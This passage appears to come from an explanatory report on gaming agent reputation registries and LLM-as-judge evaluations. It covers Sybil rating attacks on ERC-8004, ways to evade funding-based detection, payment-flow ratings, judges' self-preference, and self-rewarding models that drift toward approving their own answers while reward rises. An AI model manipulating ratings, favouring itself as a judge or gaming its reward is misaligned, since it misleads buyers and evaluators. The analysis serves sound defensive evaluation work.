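- Manipulating the average costs more than the attacker could gain.

They conclude that the registry meets none of them. It fails the first because reviewers can enter almost any number and label it however they like. Some enter scores out of 100, and others enter an agent's revenue in dollars. Selecting ratings with the same label doesn't solve the problem. On Ethereum, ratings labeled "review" have a median of 4, but a quarter of them are 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one.

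### Moving an average

The registry's built-in summary is a plain mean. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, an attacker can move the mean to any target τ with a single rating of:

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. One more rating of about −155,000 would bring its mean to zero, and the registry accepts numbers of much greater magnitude.

Limiting ratings to a maximum, v_max, rules out this attack but not a slower one. To raise the mean to τ, the attacker then needs k ratings at the maximum:

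k = n(τ − m)/(v_max − τ), rounded up

On a scale of 0 to 100, an agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten false ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90, while an agent with two ratings averaging 85 needs only one. Most agents in the registry have very few ratings. Among the agents Xiong and colleagues analysed, the median agent on each chain could reach 90 with one extra rating, and 68% to 88% of agents, depending on the chain, could reach it with five or fewer.

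Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that an attacker must control to move a result as far as they like. It is zero for the mean, because a single extreme value can do this in a sample of any size, and 50% for the median. The researchers recommend using a median or a trimmed mean, which ignores the most extreme values, and limiting each reviewer's influence.

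Using the median rating helps much less if ratings are nearly free to submit. The typical fee for submitting one was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. At Base's price, outvoting 1,552 honest ratings would cost about $4. Limiting the number of ratings per reviewer adds only the cost of opening and funding more accounts.

To estimate what an attack might be worth, the researchers looked at payments to agents on Base. Among agents with at least one traceable payment, the median agent had received $0.70 in total, 259 times the cost of a rating. That cost is therefore unlikely to deter anyone, although the ratio is based on revenue and doesn't measure an attacker's profit. The researchers suggest requiring reviewers to put down a deposit, which they lose if a dispute shows that their rating was false.

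### Evidence that a customer was real

Reviewers can attach proof of a payment or a completed task, but the registry doesn't require or check it. Depending on the chain, 98.7% to 100% of ratings had neither. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone a payment of the type that agents commonly use. Some of the others may have used free services or paid in another way, so the absence of a payment doesn't prove that a rating is fake, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether it is.

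The researchers then looked for reviewers funded from the same source. A new blockchain account generally needs a small sum to pay fees, and the ledger shows who sent it. They traced each reviewer's funding back to its first sender, then to that sender's first sender, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same account, and counted an address as the same account on all three chains. They excluded funding from smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain, because these often serve many unrelated users.

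| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents that keep an unflagged rating | 84.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% |

Across the three chains, 6,036 of 34,461 rated agents (17.5%) still have at least one rating after flagged ratings are removed. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BSC. The BSC result is hard to explain as simple self-promotion and may instead come from automated rating of many agents at once.

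### How reliable the flags are

A shared source of money is weak evidence by itself. An exchange may send money to thousands of unrelated customers from one ordinary account, and a company may fund the accounts of all its staff. Xiong and colleagues don't estimate how many honest reviewers their method flags.

The payment data give some reason for caution. On Base, 770 ratings came with a declared proof of payment, and the method flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as for ratings without proof. In 669 cases the proof pointed to a real payment, nearly always into one marketplace's shared escrow account. At least about 600 of the flagged ratings must therefore refer to real payments. The payers might be attackers paying their own agents, or customers whose accounts the same platform had funded, and the shared escrow makes it difficult to tell which.

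The behaviour of some groups is stronger evidence against them. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them made no further transactions. On BSC, 20 accounts with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that chain. On Ethereum, nine linked accounts wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of these ratings were perfect scores.

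The Base group also shows how the funding method can miss an attacker, since it leaves out money that arrives through a smart contract. Someone who knows the method could send money through a contract, or withdraw it separately from several exchanges. An evaluator can reduce both kinds of error by looking for shared funding and repetitive behaviour together, and by letting reviewers contest a flag.

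### Who is supposed to filter the ratings

The standard's developers knew about Sybil identities but chose to leave the problem to others. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) originally required an agent to authorise a customer before the customer could leave feedback. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept this requirement but acknowledged that it only partly prevents spam, since an agent can authorise accounts that its owner controls. An agent could presumably also refuse to authorise customers who might complain.

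The version now in use has dropped the requirement. Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and approved operators, according to Quicknode's (2026) guide to its own registry explorer. Users of the built-in summary must specify which reviewers to include, and the specification warns that unfiltered results are open to Sybil attacks. CryptoSlate describes the registry as a shared record from which marketplaces, insurers and auditors can each calculate their own scores.

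This division of labour makes sense because a fixed filter in the registry would give attackers a single target and impose one operator's errors on everyone. But an agent that reads the registry today has few established filters to choose from, and Xiong and colleagues recommend supplying a default filter that limits the combined influence of accounts with the same funder.

EigenTrust would not be a ready substitute, because it needs a dense network of endorsements. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* analysed Ethereum up to 9 June 2026 and found that about 95% of registered agents had no recorded customers and that agents rarely rated each other. One reader of the analysis pointed out that agents may be dealing with each other in ways the blockchain does not record.

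### Ratings based on payments

A seller with two accounts can inflate its own score by rating one from the other, and requiring a payment with every rating would not prevent this, because the seller keeps the money. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a rating that gives an attacker credit only for money it pays to somebody else. The paper tests the rating on records of x402, a protocol for small automatic payments between programs. The data cover 66 million payments made between March and August 2026, with a total value of $6.1 million and a median of one cent.

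Anduin represents the payments as a graph with buyers on one side and providers on the other. Each link has a capacity equal to the amount the buyer has paid the provider in the past 90 days. To rate a provider unfamiliar to a buyer, Anduin looks for routes with three links. The first runs from the buyer to a provider it already uses, the second from there to another customer of that provider, and the third from that customer to the unfamiliar provider. The rating is the maximum flow through all such routes.

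For example, suppose a buyer has paid its usual provider $4. One other customer has paid $8 each to the usual provider and a new one, and a second customer has paid each of them $1. The buyer's $4 limits the new provider's rating to 4. This limit often produces ties. For 78% of buyers, several providers had the same rating. Ramji and colleagues therefore tried two looser versions. Summed flow applies the buyer's $4 separately to each customer, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. Amplified flow multiplies the $4 by the number of customers who have paid both providers and lets them share the total, which gives 8.

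### Why false accounts add nothing

The paper proves that if an attacker pays m dollars to honest providers, none of the three ratings can exceed m, however many accounts the attacker opens. The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses, and that no honest customer has paid the provider the attacker is promoting. Under these assumptions, every route to that provider passes through one of the attacker's own buyer accounts.

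An attacker's account can be on such a route only if it has paid a provider that the buyer uses. The links between those providers and the attacker's accounts form a cut, meaning that removing them would separate the buyer from the promoted provider. Flow cannot exceed the total capacity of a cut, which here is m. For summed flow, each of the attacker's accounts likewise contributes no more than it has paid to providers that the buyer uses. Payments among the attacker's own accounts lie beyond the cut, so they cannot raise the limit.

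The first assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the attacker runs a cheap, honest service and the buyer has paid it $1. A hundred false accounts can each pay that service $1 and the promoted provider $1, reusing the same money. Under summed or amplified flow, this raises the promoted provider's rating to 100 for a few dollars in fees. Under plain maximum flow, the rating stays at 1 because it is capped at what the buyer itself has spent on the route. Plain maximum flow, the version with the most ties, is therefore the safest if an attacker might already be among the buyer's suppliers.

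### Accuracy and the cost of an attack

To measure accuracy, Ramji and colleagues calculated ratings from payments up to 21 June 2026 and checked which new provider each buyer paid next. Of 136,646 buyers, only 813 paid a suitable new provider within 30 days. The researchers then calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to put its own provider first, or among the first 25, for all 813 buyers:

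| Rating rule | Buyer's actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Collaborative filtering scores a provider that is new to a buyer by counting its customers who also use one of the buyer's current providers. An attacker can inflate this score with many accounts that each make two tiny payments, one to one of those providers and one to the provider being promoted. Amplified flow is about as accurate, but manipulating it costs $8,259, which is 23 times as much and equals 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent altogether. For an attacker who only wants a place in the top 25, it costs 11 times as much as manipulating collaborative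 filtering.

The paper's summary pairs the 20% with a slightly higher accuracy of 23.6%, but the 23.6% comes from a version that uses the logarithm of the amounts paid. The table uses dollars plus fees as the weighting for both accuracy and cost in all three flow ratings.

An attacker could target only the largest buyer, which accounted for $12,612, or 31% of all spending. Reaching first place in that buyer's ranking costs $291 under amplified flow, compared with $1.86 under collaborative filtering. Spending $291 could be a good investment if the buyer then moves even a small part of its spending to the attacker's provider. The true cost may be lower than these figures, because the attacker receives real services for the money it pays to honest providers and may be able to use or resell them.

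The accuracy test measures whether a rating predicts what buyers purchase, but buyers can choose poorly. About half of the buyer-provider links consisted of a single payment, and a disappointed customer who never returns adds as much to a rating as a satisfied one who pays the same amount. The most accurate weighting tested counted the days on which a buyer paid a provider, and it ranked the buyer's actual choice first for 25.5% of buyers. It also forces an attacker to spend time as well as money, though the researchers did not estimate the monetary cost of the delay.

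Ramji and colleagues did this work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most of these payments. Circle would benefit if agents came to need a payment history to be trusted. Readers can check the proof themselves, but the accuracy and cost figures come from a single analysis by Circle.

### Newcomers

A buyer that has never paid anyone has no starting point in Anduin's graph, so every provider is unrated for that buyer. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a list of approved providers, which gives some power back to whoever compiles the list. A new provider also has no rating until it receives a payment from a customer who shares a supplier with the buyer.

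AgentRank-UC is more generous to newcomers because it guarantees every agent a small score through p. If the operator spreads p evenly, false accounts receive the same guarantee, so an attacker can collect it once for each account it registers. Krishanamachari and Rajesh propose giving verified agents a larger share and letting the influence of new accounts grow gradually. Honest newcomers without credentials then have to wait as long as an attacker's accounts to gain influence.

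## When a model is judged by itself or a related model

Testers often use language models to judge AI answers, and the judge may be the model that wrote the answer or a closely related one. This resembles a seller on an open registry rating itself from a second account, except that it isn't hidden. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that OpenAI's models are the most popular judges for medical benchmarks. An OpenAI model tested on these benchmarks will therefore often be judged by a related model.

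Self-preference is a judge's tendency to grade its own output higher than the quality warrants. It can extend to the output of related models, such as those built from the same base model or training data. A developer can exploit this by choosing a related judge and publishing the result.

### Recognition, familiarity and shared errors

An early explanation for why models favour their own writing was that they recognise it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Each model summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, then saw its own summary beside one by a person or another model. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, and all three models favoured their own. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the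 time. Across the trained versions, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them.

Panickssery and colleagues also labelled each summary with its writer's name and then swapped the labels. On one collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary falsely labelled as theirs. On the other, the swap had no clear effect. The researchers accepted that a correlation could not prove that models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them.

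Current judges favor their own answers about as much whether or not they are told who wrote each one. When Ansari and colleagues gave eight models this information, the average advantage a judge gave its own answer fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places in a ranking of eight. Hiding names is therefore a weak safeguard, and a judge might still respond to its own style without any label.

Familiarity is a broader explanation. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and it may give higher grades to text it finds easy to predict. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges assigned tokens in a related model's answers about twice the probability of tokens in an unrelated model's answers. Adding this difference to a statistical model of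 the verdicts reduced the estimated effect of shared family by 61%. The researchers do not treat the 61% as the share of the effect caused by familiarity, because a judge may also find good writing easier to predict.

A judge with no preference for its own style can still favour its own model, because both make the same mistakes. Suppose a judge detects errors only on questions it can solve itself. Its own model and a rival each fail 20 questions out of 100, and 10 of those questions are the same for both. The judge misses all 20 of its own model's errors but only 10 of the rival's, so it scores them 100 and 90 when both should score 80.

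### Separating bias from quality

An evaluator can estimate the bias with a crossed design, in which every judge grades every model's answers. Suppose models X and Y write answers x and y, and each model then scores both:

| | Answer x | Answer y |
|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 8 | 6 |
| Judge Y | 7 | 7 |

Let d be the true advantage of x over y, and let b be the bonus that each judge adds to its own answer. Judge X's scores give d + b = 2, and judge Y's give d − b = 0. Solving these gives a bonus of 1 point and a true advantage for x of 1 point. It doesn't matter if one judge is stricter overall, because each equation compares two scores from the same judge.

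Reading along the rows would misleadingly suggest that X favours itself by 2 points and Y not at all. When Awuni and colleagues applied this method to their 9,312 comparisons, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, but the results had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' abilities. The researchers instead compared different judges' verdicts on the same family's answers, which corresponds to reading down the columns. Every family then did better with its own judge, by between 3.4 percentage points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. Column comparisons work for each family separately only if the judges are equally generous overall. The researchers ensured this by having each judge divide one point between two answers.

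The calculation in the example assumes that both bonuses are equal, but the four scores cannot confirm this. The same scores would result if X had a bonus of 2, Y had none, and the answers were equally good. They would also result if Y had a bonus of 2, X had none, and x were better by 2. Under this model, the scores determine only the sum of the two bonuses.

The assumption that two models give their own answers equal bonuses can fail badly. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models grade their own and one another's answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions scored from 1 to 10. GPT-5.2 gave itself 8.67 and gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a score of 7.91. Claude gave itself 8.52 and GPT 8.49. If the bonuses were equal, GPT would be better by about 0.37 points, but the other three judges put Claude ahead by 0.07 on average. If they are right, GPT's bonus was about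 0.83 and Claude's was close to zero.

The method also cannot detect a bonus when an answer already has the top score, and a one-point difference may mean more from one judge than from another. If X favors detailed answers and x is detailed, while Y favors brief answers and y is brief, the scores will look like self-preference even if authorship affects neither judge's scores. If both judges overrate long answers, the calculation counts length as quality.

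### Measurements on current models

Ansari and colleagues used a crossed design with eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. Each model answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in the course of their work, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing the authors' names. The researchers compared the rank that a judge gave its own answer with the average rank that the other seven judges gave the same answer. The ranks below follow from the win rates and differences they published:

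| Model | Average rank from the other judges | Rank from itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

All eight models favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 may be more biased than its figure suggests, because the other judges already ranked it second on average and it could move itself up by only about one place.

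Simpler measures give different results. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above only 30% of its competitors, but the other judges ranked it even lower. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, yet it ranked them above 94% of competing answers. It was probably a strict marker in general, so its low scores do not show that it was impartial.

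Before ranking the answers, the judges had scored them on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. Removing these criteria left the average bias almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. The bias was smaller in 200 simulated consultations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on the length of the conversation. The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the judge, but not which judge is right, because the doctors' review of the answers was incomplete.

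More specific criteria may reduce self-preference if they require less subjective judgment. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined judges that apply a separate checklist to each conversation in HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Gemma-4B, a small model, overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while the Llama models showed no strong preference. The bias was comparatively low on criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether an answer followed an instruction.

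### Judges that taught the model they grade

Related models can come from different developers, because developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one, which may belong to another company. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied what happens when the larger model, or a relative of it, later grades the smaller one. They define preference leakage as the judge inflating the score because the smaller model has learned features the judge favours, such as its style or formatting.

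The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B write answers to 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. For example, one copy of Mistral 7B was trained on GPT-4o's answers and another on Gemini's. Both copies then answered the same test questions, and GPT-4o and Gemini each judged both sets of answers.

The leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under the two judges. If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. The averages over two benchmarks were:

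| Teachers, who also judged | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The measure captures only disagreement between two judges, so the scores near zero do not prove that GPT-4o and Llama were impartial. The scores would also be near zero if the two judges had similar preferences and each favoured both students.

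Leakage increased with the share of training data that came from the teacher. It was strongest in the smallest students, perhaps because they could learn little beyond surface features. Because most developers do not disclose their training data, an evaluator often cannot tell which judges are related to a model. Training a model directly on a judge's verdicts also creates a feedback loop, which the next section covers.

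*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) looked for similar effects among judges that handle both images and text. Among models built on Qwen, the judge favored the related model in 9 of 12 pairings. This is weak evidence by itself, since 12 coin tosses would produce at least nine heads about 7% of the time.

### When the judge's own answer may be better

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right, especially if it is a strong model. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics, knowledge and programming tasks with verifiable answers. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Models that solved more tasks were more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90.

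Much of the strongest models' self-preference was legitimate. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with another model's in cases where only one was correct. When it chose its own answer, it was right 97% of the time. But when the other model's answer was correct, Qwen still chose its own 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because Qwen's answer was seldom the wrong one. Suppose its answer is correct in 96 of 100 such pairs, and it chooses its own answer in all 96 of those and in 86% of the other four. About 97% of its choices in its own favour are then correct. A judge that always chose its own answer would be right 96% of the time, so a high figure is poor evidence of careful judging.

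*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) questioned whether a judge shows self-preference even when it wrongly chooses its own answer. A judge that cannot solve a question may be unable to recognise the correct answer, and would then often choose a wrong one whoever wrote it. The researchers therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured how much less often the judge chose the replacement.

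Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control. The effect reversed for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the two news collections that Panickssery and colleagues had used, where each model was 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. GPT-5, also a language model, decided which summaries were inferior, so those labels may contain errors too.

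Some larger models still clearly preferred their own answers. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B was 23 points more likely to choose its own wrong answer than another model's. Chen and colleagues found that asking judges to reason before giving a verdict reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent results, and Qwen models often became more biased.

The control shows that much of the problem may be poor judging rather than favouritism, but poor judging can still distort a ranking. In the earlier example, the judge treated both models' errors alike on the questions it could not solve, yet its own model gained 10 points because all of that model's errors were on those questions. An answer key or a more capable judge would fix this. An equally weak judge from another developer would mainly change which model benefits.

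### Panels and rotating judges

When there is no answer key, evaluators can use several judges from different developers. If one judge in a panel of K is related to a model, averaging the panel's scores reduces the bonus that judge gives the model to 1/K of its size. If every model has one related judge on the panel and all the bonuses are equal, they cancel out when evaluators compare the models.

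A panel's verdicts depend partly on which judges are on it. Awuni and colleagues started from a panel with one judge from each of their four families. When they used panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the models, 18.5% of the outcomes changed. Their judges also picked a different winner in 55% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. An evaluator therefore needs to show each pair in both orders, whichever judges are on the panel.

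Having every judge grade every answer is expensive, so Zhu and colleagues propose that the judges take turns. If there are five judges and the model gives five answers to each question, the first judge grades the first answer, the second judge grades the second, and so on. If the model gives only one answer per question, the judges take turns across the questions. The evaluator should shuffle the questions first so that one judge does not receive all those on the same topic.

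Their argument for this method, called CyclicJudge, divides the variance of a model's average score into parts. Let g be the variance between the model's answers to the same question, j the variance between judges' average scores for the model, and e the remaining noise. K is the number of judges on the panel and N is the total number of grades. The choice of questions adds the same variance to every method, so the table leaves it out. The third column gives the resulting standard deviation for GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, where g = 0.076, j = 0.339, e = 0.564, K = 5 and N = 400. The last column shows how often the leader among all five models differed from the leader under the full panel:

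| Method | Variance | Standard deviation for GPT-5.2 | Different leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | j + (g + e)/N | 0.58 | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | (g + j + e)/N | 0.05 | 33% |
| All five judges for each answer | (Kg + e)/N | 0.05 | 27% |
| Judges in rotation | (g + e)/N | 0.04 | 20% |

With a single judge, j remains no matter how many answers that judge grades. Random assignment averages it out gradually. Rotation removes it because each judge grades equally often, so lenient and strict judges balance exactly. Having all five judges grade each answer also removes j, but the same number of grades then covers only a fifth as many answers, so variation between answers adds five times as much variance to the average score.

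The benefit depends on the benchmark. On MindEval, which tests conversations about mental health, a single judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 20% of trials, and the other three methods never did. In all these figures, the full panel's average is taken as the correct result. Rotation reproduces that average at low cost, but it also reproduces any bias in it. On MindEval, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored itself 0.41 points higher than the panel's average and scored every rival lower than the panel did. The panel's average already includes a fifth of any such bonus.

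### Leaving out relatives

An evaluator can remove that remaining bonus by not using a judge to grade related models. But dropping those scores can introduce a new error, as the MT-Bench results show. With all five judges, Gemini 3 Flash came first with 8.75, followed by GPT-5.2 with 8.72 and Claude with 8.61. Without the score each model gave itself, GPT leads with 8.73, Claude has 8.64 and Gemini falls to third with 8.47.

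Gemini falls because it was the most lenient judge. It loses the 9.88 it gave itself, while GPT and Claude keep the 9.71 and 9.62 it gave them. A fairer method compares each pair of models using only judges unrelated to both. This puts Gemini back in first place, 0.09 points ahead of Claude and 0.16 ahead of GPT, with Claude leading GPT by 0.07. These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

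Excluding related models from judging also becomes difficult when a few developers supply most of the capable judges. An evaluator can exclude only the related judges it knows about, and it may not know that a developer trained its model on answers from another company's judge.

### The panels behind the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis uses panels of judge models from three developers in AA-Briefcase, the office-project benchmark that makes up 15% of its Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash compare pairs of submissions, while older models from the same developers check single submissions against a rubric. One judge from the panel decides each verdict, and Artificial Analysis balances how often each judge is chosen, which is close to rotation. The same judge handles a given rubric check for every model, so a strict judge is equally strict with all of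 them.

When a Claude model competes against a GPT model, each has a related judge deciding about a third of the comparisons, so equal biases cancel out. A model from a developer without a judge on the panel has nothing to offset its opponent's advantage. Suppose a related judge raises a model's win rate by 6 percentage points, roughly the effect that Awuni and colleagues found. The Claude model's overall win rate against a model with no related judge would then be 2 points too high. Between evenly matched models, that equals about 14 Elo points, or a tenth of a point on the index if it applied to the whole benchmark. A stronger bias, such as the one GPT-5.6 Sol showed in the medical rankings, could matter more.

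Excluding judges related to the model being graded would conflict with the rule that one judge handles each rubric check for every model. If Claude normally handled a check, another judge would have to grade Claude's submissions, and a difference in strictness between the two judges could change the result.

In other parts of the index, OpenAI models are still the only LLM judges. GPT-5.6 Luna grades three benchmarks and GPT-6 Luna grades FrontierCode. Together, these four benchmarks carry 45% of the weight. The risk differs by benchmark. On AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, the judge compares an answer with a known solution, and FrontierCode also runs tests. On GDP.pdf, the judge sees the answer and one criterion but not the source document, so it has less to check the answer against.

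### Human verdicts and errors all judges share

To calibrate judges, an evaluator can have people grade a random sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them, then compare each judge's scores with theirs. If a judge scores its own model 0.6 points above the human scores and other models 0.2 points above them, it gives its own model a bonus of 0.4 points. The evaluator can subtract that bonus from the judge's scores for its own model on the remaining answers, or drop the judge if the bonus varies too much to correct.

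The sample has to be fairly large. If a judge's score typically differs from the human one by 1.5 points in either direction, the evaluator needs about 220 answers per model to estimate the average gap to within 0.2 points. The correction also may not carry over to other tests. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval.

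People disagree too. Awuni and colleagues collected human verdicts on 400 pairs of answers, and the two annotators they retained agreed on only 266. On those 266 pairs, the panel matched the human verdict 57% of the time, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched it 42% of the time. Accounting for the human verdicts did not reduce the measured preference for related models, which makes it less likely that differences in answer quality explained the preference.

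Human verdicts are still necessary because panels cannot remove errors that all their judges share. Kohli tested nine judges, and all nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In about half of these cases, the judges reported a contradiction where people had seen none.

Judge models may also share a bias toward longer answers. Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, even after they accounted for which model wrote it and which model judged it. Longer answers may be more complete, but if they are not, rotating the judges or excluding related models would not remove the advantage. Doctors could test whether longer answers are more complete by grading short and long answers to the same questions, provided that they check the content and are not swayed by length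 themselves.

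## When an evaluation's results feed back into its own evidence

A biased judge does more damage when its scores shape the evidence for the next evaluation. This happens, for example, when a developer trains the next model, or the next judge, on the answers that scored best. In a self-referencing loop like this, a score helps produce the evidence that later supports it. Endorsement rings do this within a single calculation, while the loops described here build up over training steps, rounds of work or successive product versions.

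### A toy model of accumulating bias

The following toy model is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose that a share L of each new score rests on the previous score and the rest on fresh, accurate evidence, and that each round adds a bias b. The error then changes as follows:

new error = L × old error + b

The error settles at b/(1 − L), where the old and new values are equal. With L = 0.8, that is 5b. If b is one point, the error is 1 point after the first round, 1.8 after the second and 3.4 after the fifth, and it approaches 5. On a chart, this looks like a system that improves quickly and then levels off, even if its quality never changes.

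Halving b would halve the settled error to 2.5 points. Lowering L from 0.8 to 0.5 instead, by using more fresh evidence, would reduce the error to 2 points. If L is 1, no fresh evidence enters and the error grows by b every round without limit. Real loops can be worse than this model because training optimizes for whatever the judge overrates, which may increase b as well.

### Models trained on their own verdicts

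In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had Meta's Llama 2 70B write several answers to each prompt, grade them, and train on pairs of higher- and lower-graded answers. After three rounds, the model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard and had become better at grading. But AlpacaEval also uses an LLM judge, so the result is weak evidence of what people would have preferred. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that early self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics.

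Training of this kind can also make a model worse while its reward rises. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, trained Cohere's small model Command R7B to follow instructions with several requirements. Another model had turned each prompt into a checklist, and Command R7B decided whether its own answers met each item. The researchers measured its real progress with IFEval, whose requirements a program can check:

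| Judge during training | Training steps | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself | 400 | 55.1% |
| The starting model, kept fixed | 200 | 73.8% |
| The model itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.0% |
| A program that checks the rules | 500 | 88.9% |

A model that grades its own answers can earn more reward by writing better answers or by approving more of them. Both changes alter the same parameters, and nothing in the training favours writing better answers over approving more. Without safeguards, the judge drifts towards approving almost everything. A fixed copy of the starting model was too weak a judge to help but did no harm, which suggests that the drift depended on the judge changing along with the model. The runs differ in length, so this comparison is rough.

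The safeguards included training the judge on examples with known correct verdicts, taking several votes on each item, and penalising the judge for approving items in answers that had failed overall. They turned a large loss into a three-point gain, which was still far smaller than the gain with a separate judge.

Other methods replace the judge with a majority vote and, as in Wang and Heckel's experiment, reward the model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one of them, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. For example, a model might answer a question ten times, giving the same wrong answer three times and seven other wrong answers once each. The vote wrongly rewards the three matching answers but gives the other seven nothing, so seven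 of the ten rewards are correct even though the majority answer is wrong.

Self-generated rewards can work well on small sets of questions. In one study, majority voting raised a mathematics model's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 12.9% to 40.2%. In another study, however, every self-generated reward eventually led to collapse when the training set was large, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that only models specialised in mathematics benefited from majority voting. One general model improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps.

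These results differ partly because errors are shared across questions in some cases and not in others. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) concludes that self-generated labels can replace checked ones when the model's mistakes are rare and specific to individual questions, but not when it has widespread misconceptions. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), all questions simultaneously reinforce a habit that affects every answer, such as a preference for a particular number. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every problem.

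Average accuracy can hide the damage. Gupta and Joshi cite results from three models that together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, yet their average accuracy stayed flat or rose. This is presumably because they became more consistent on problems they could already sometimes solve.

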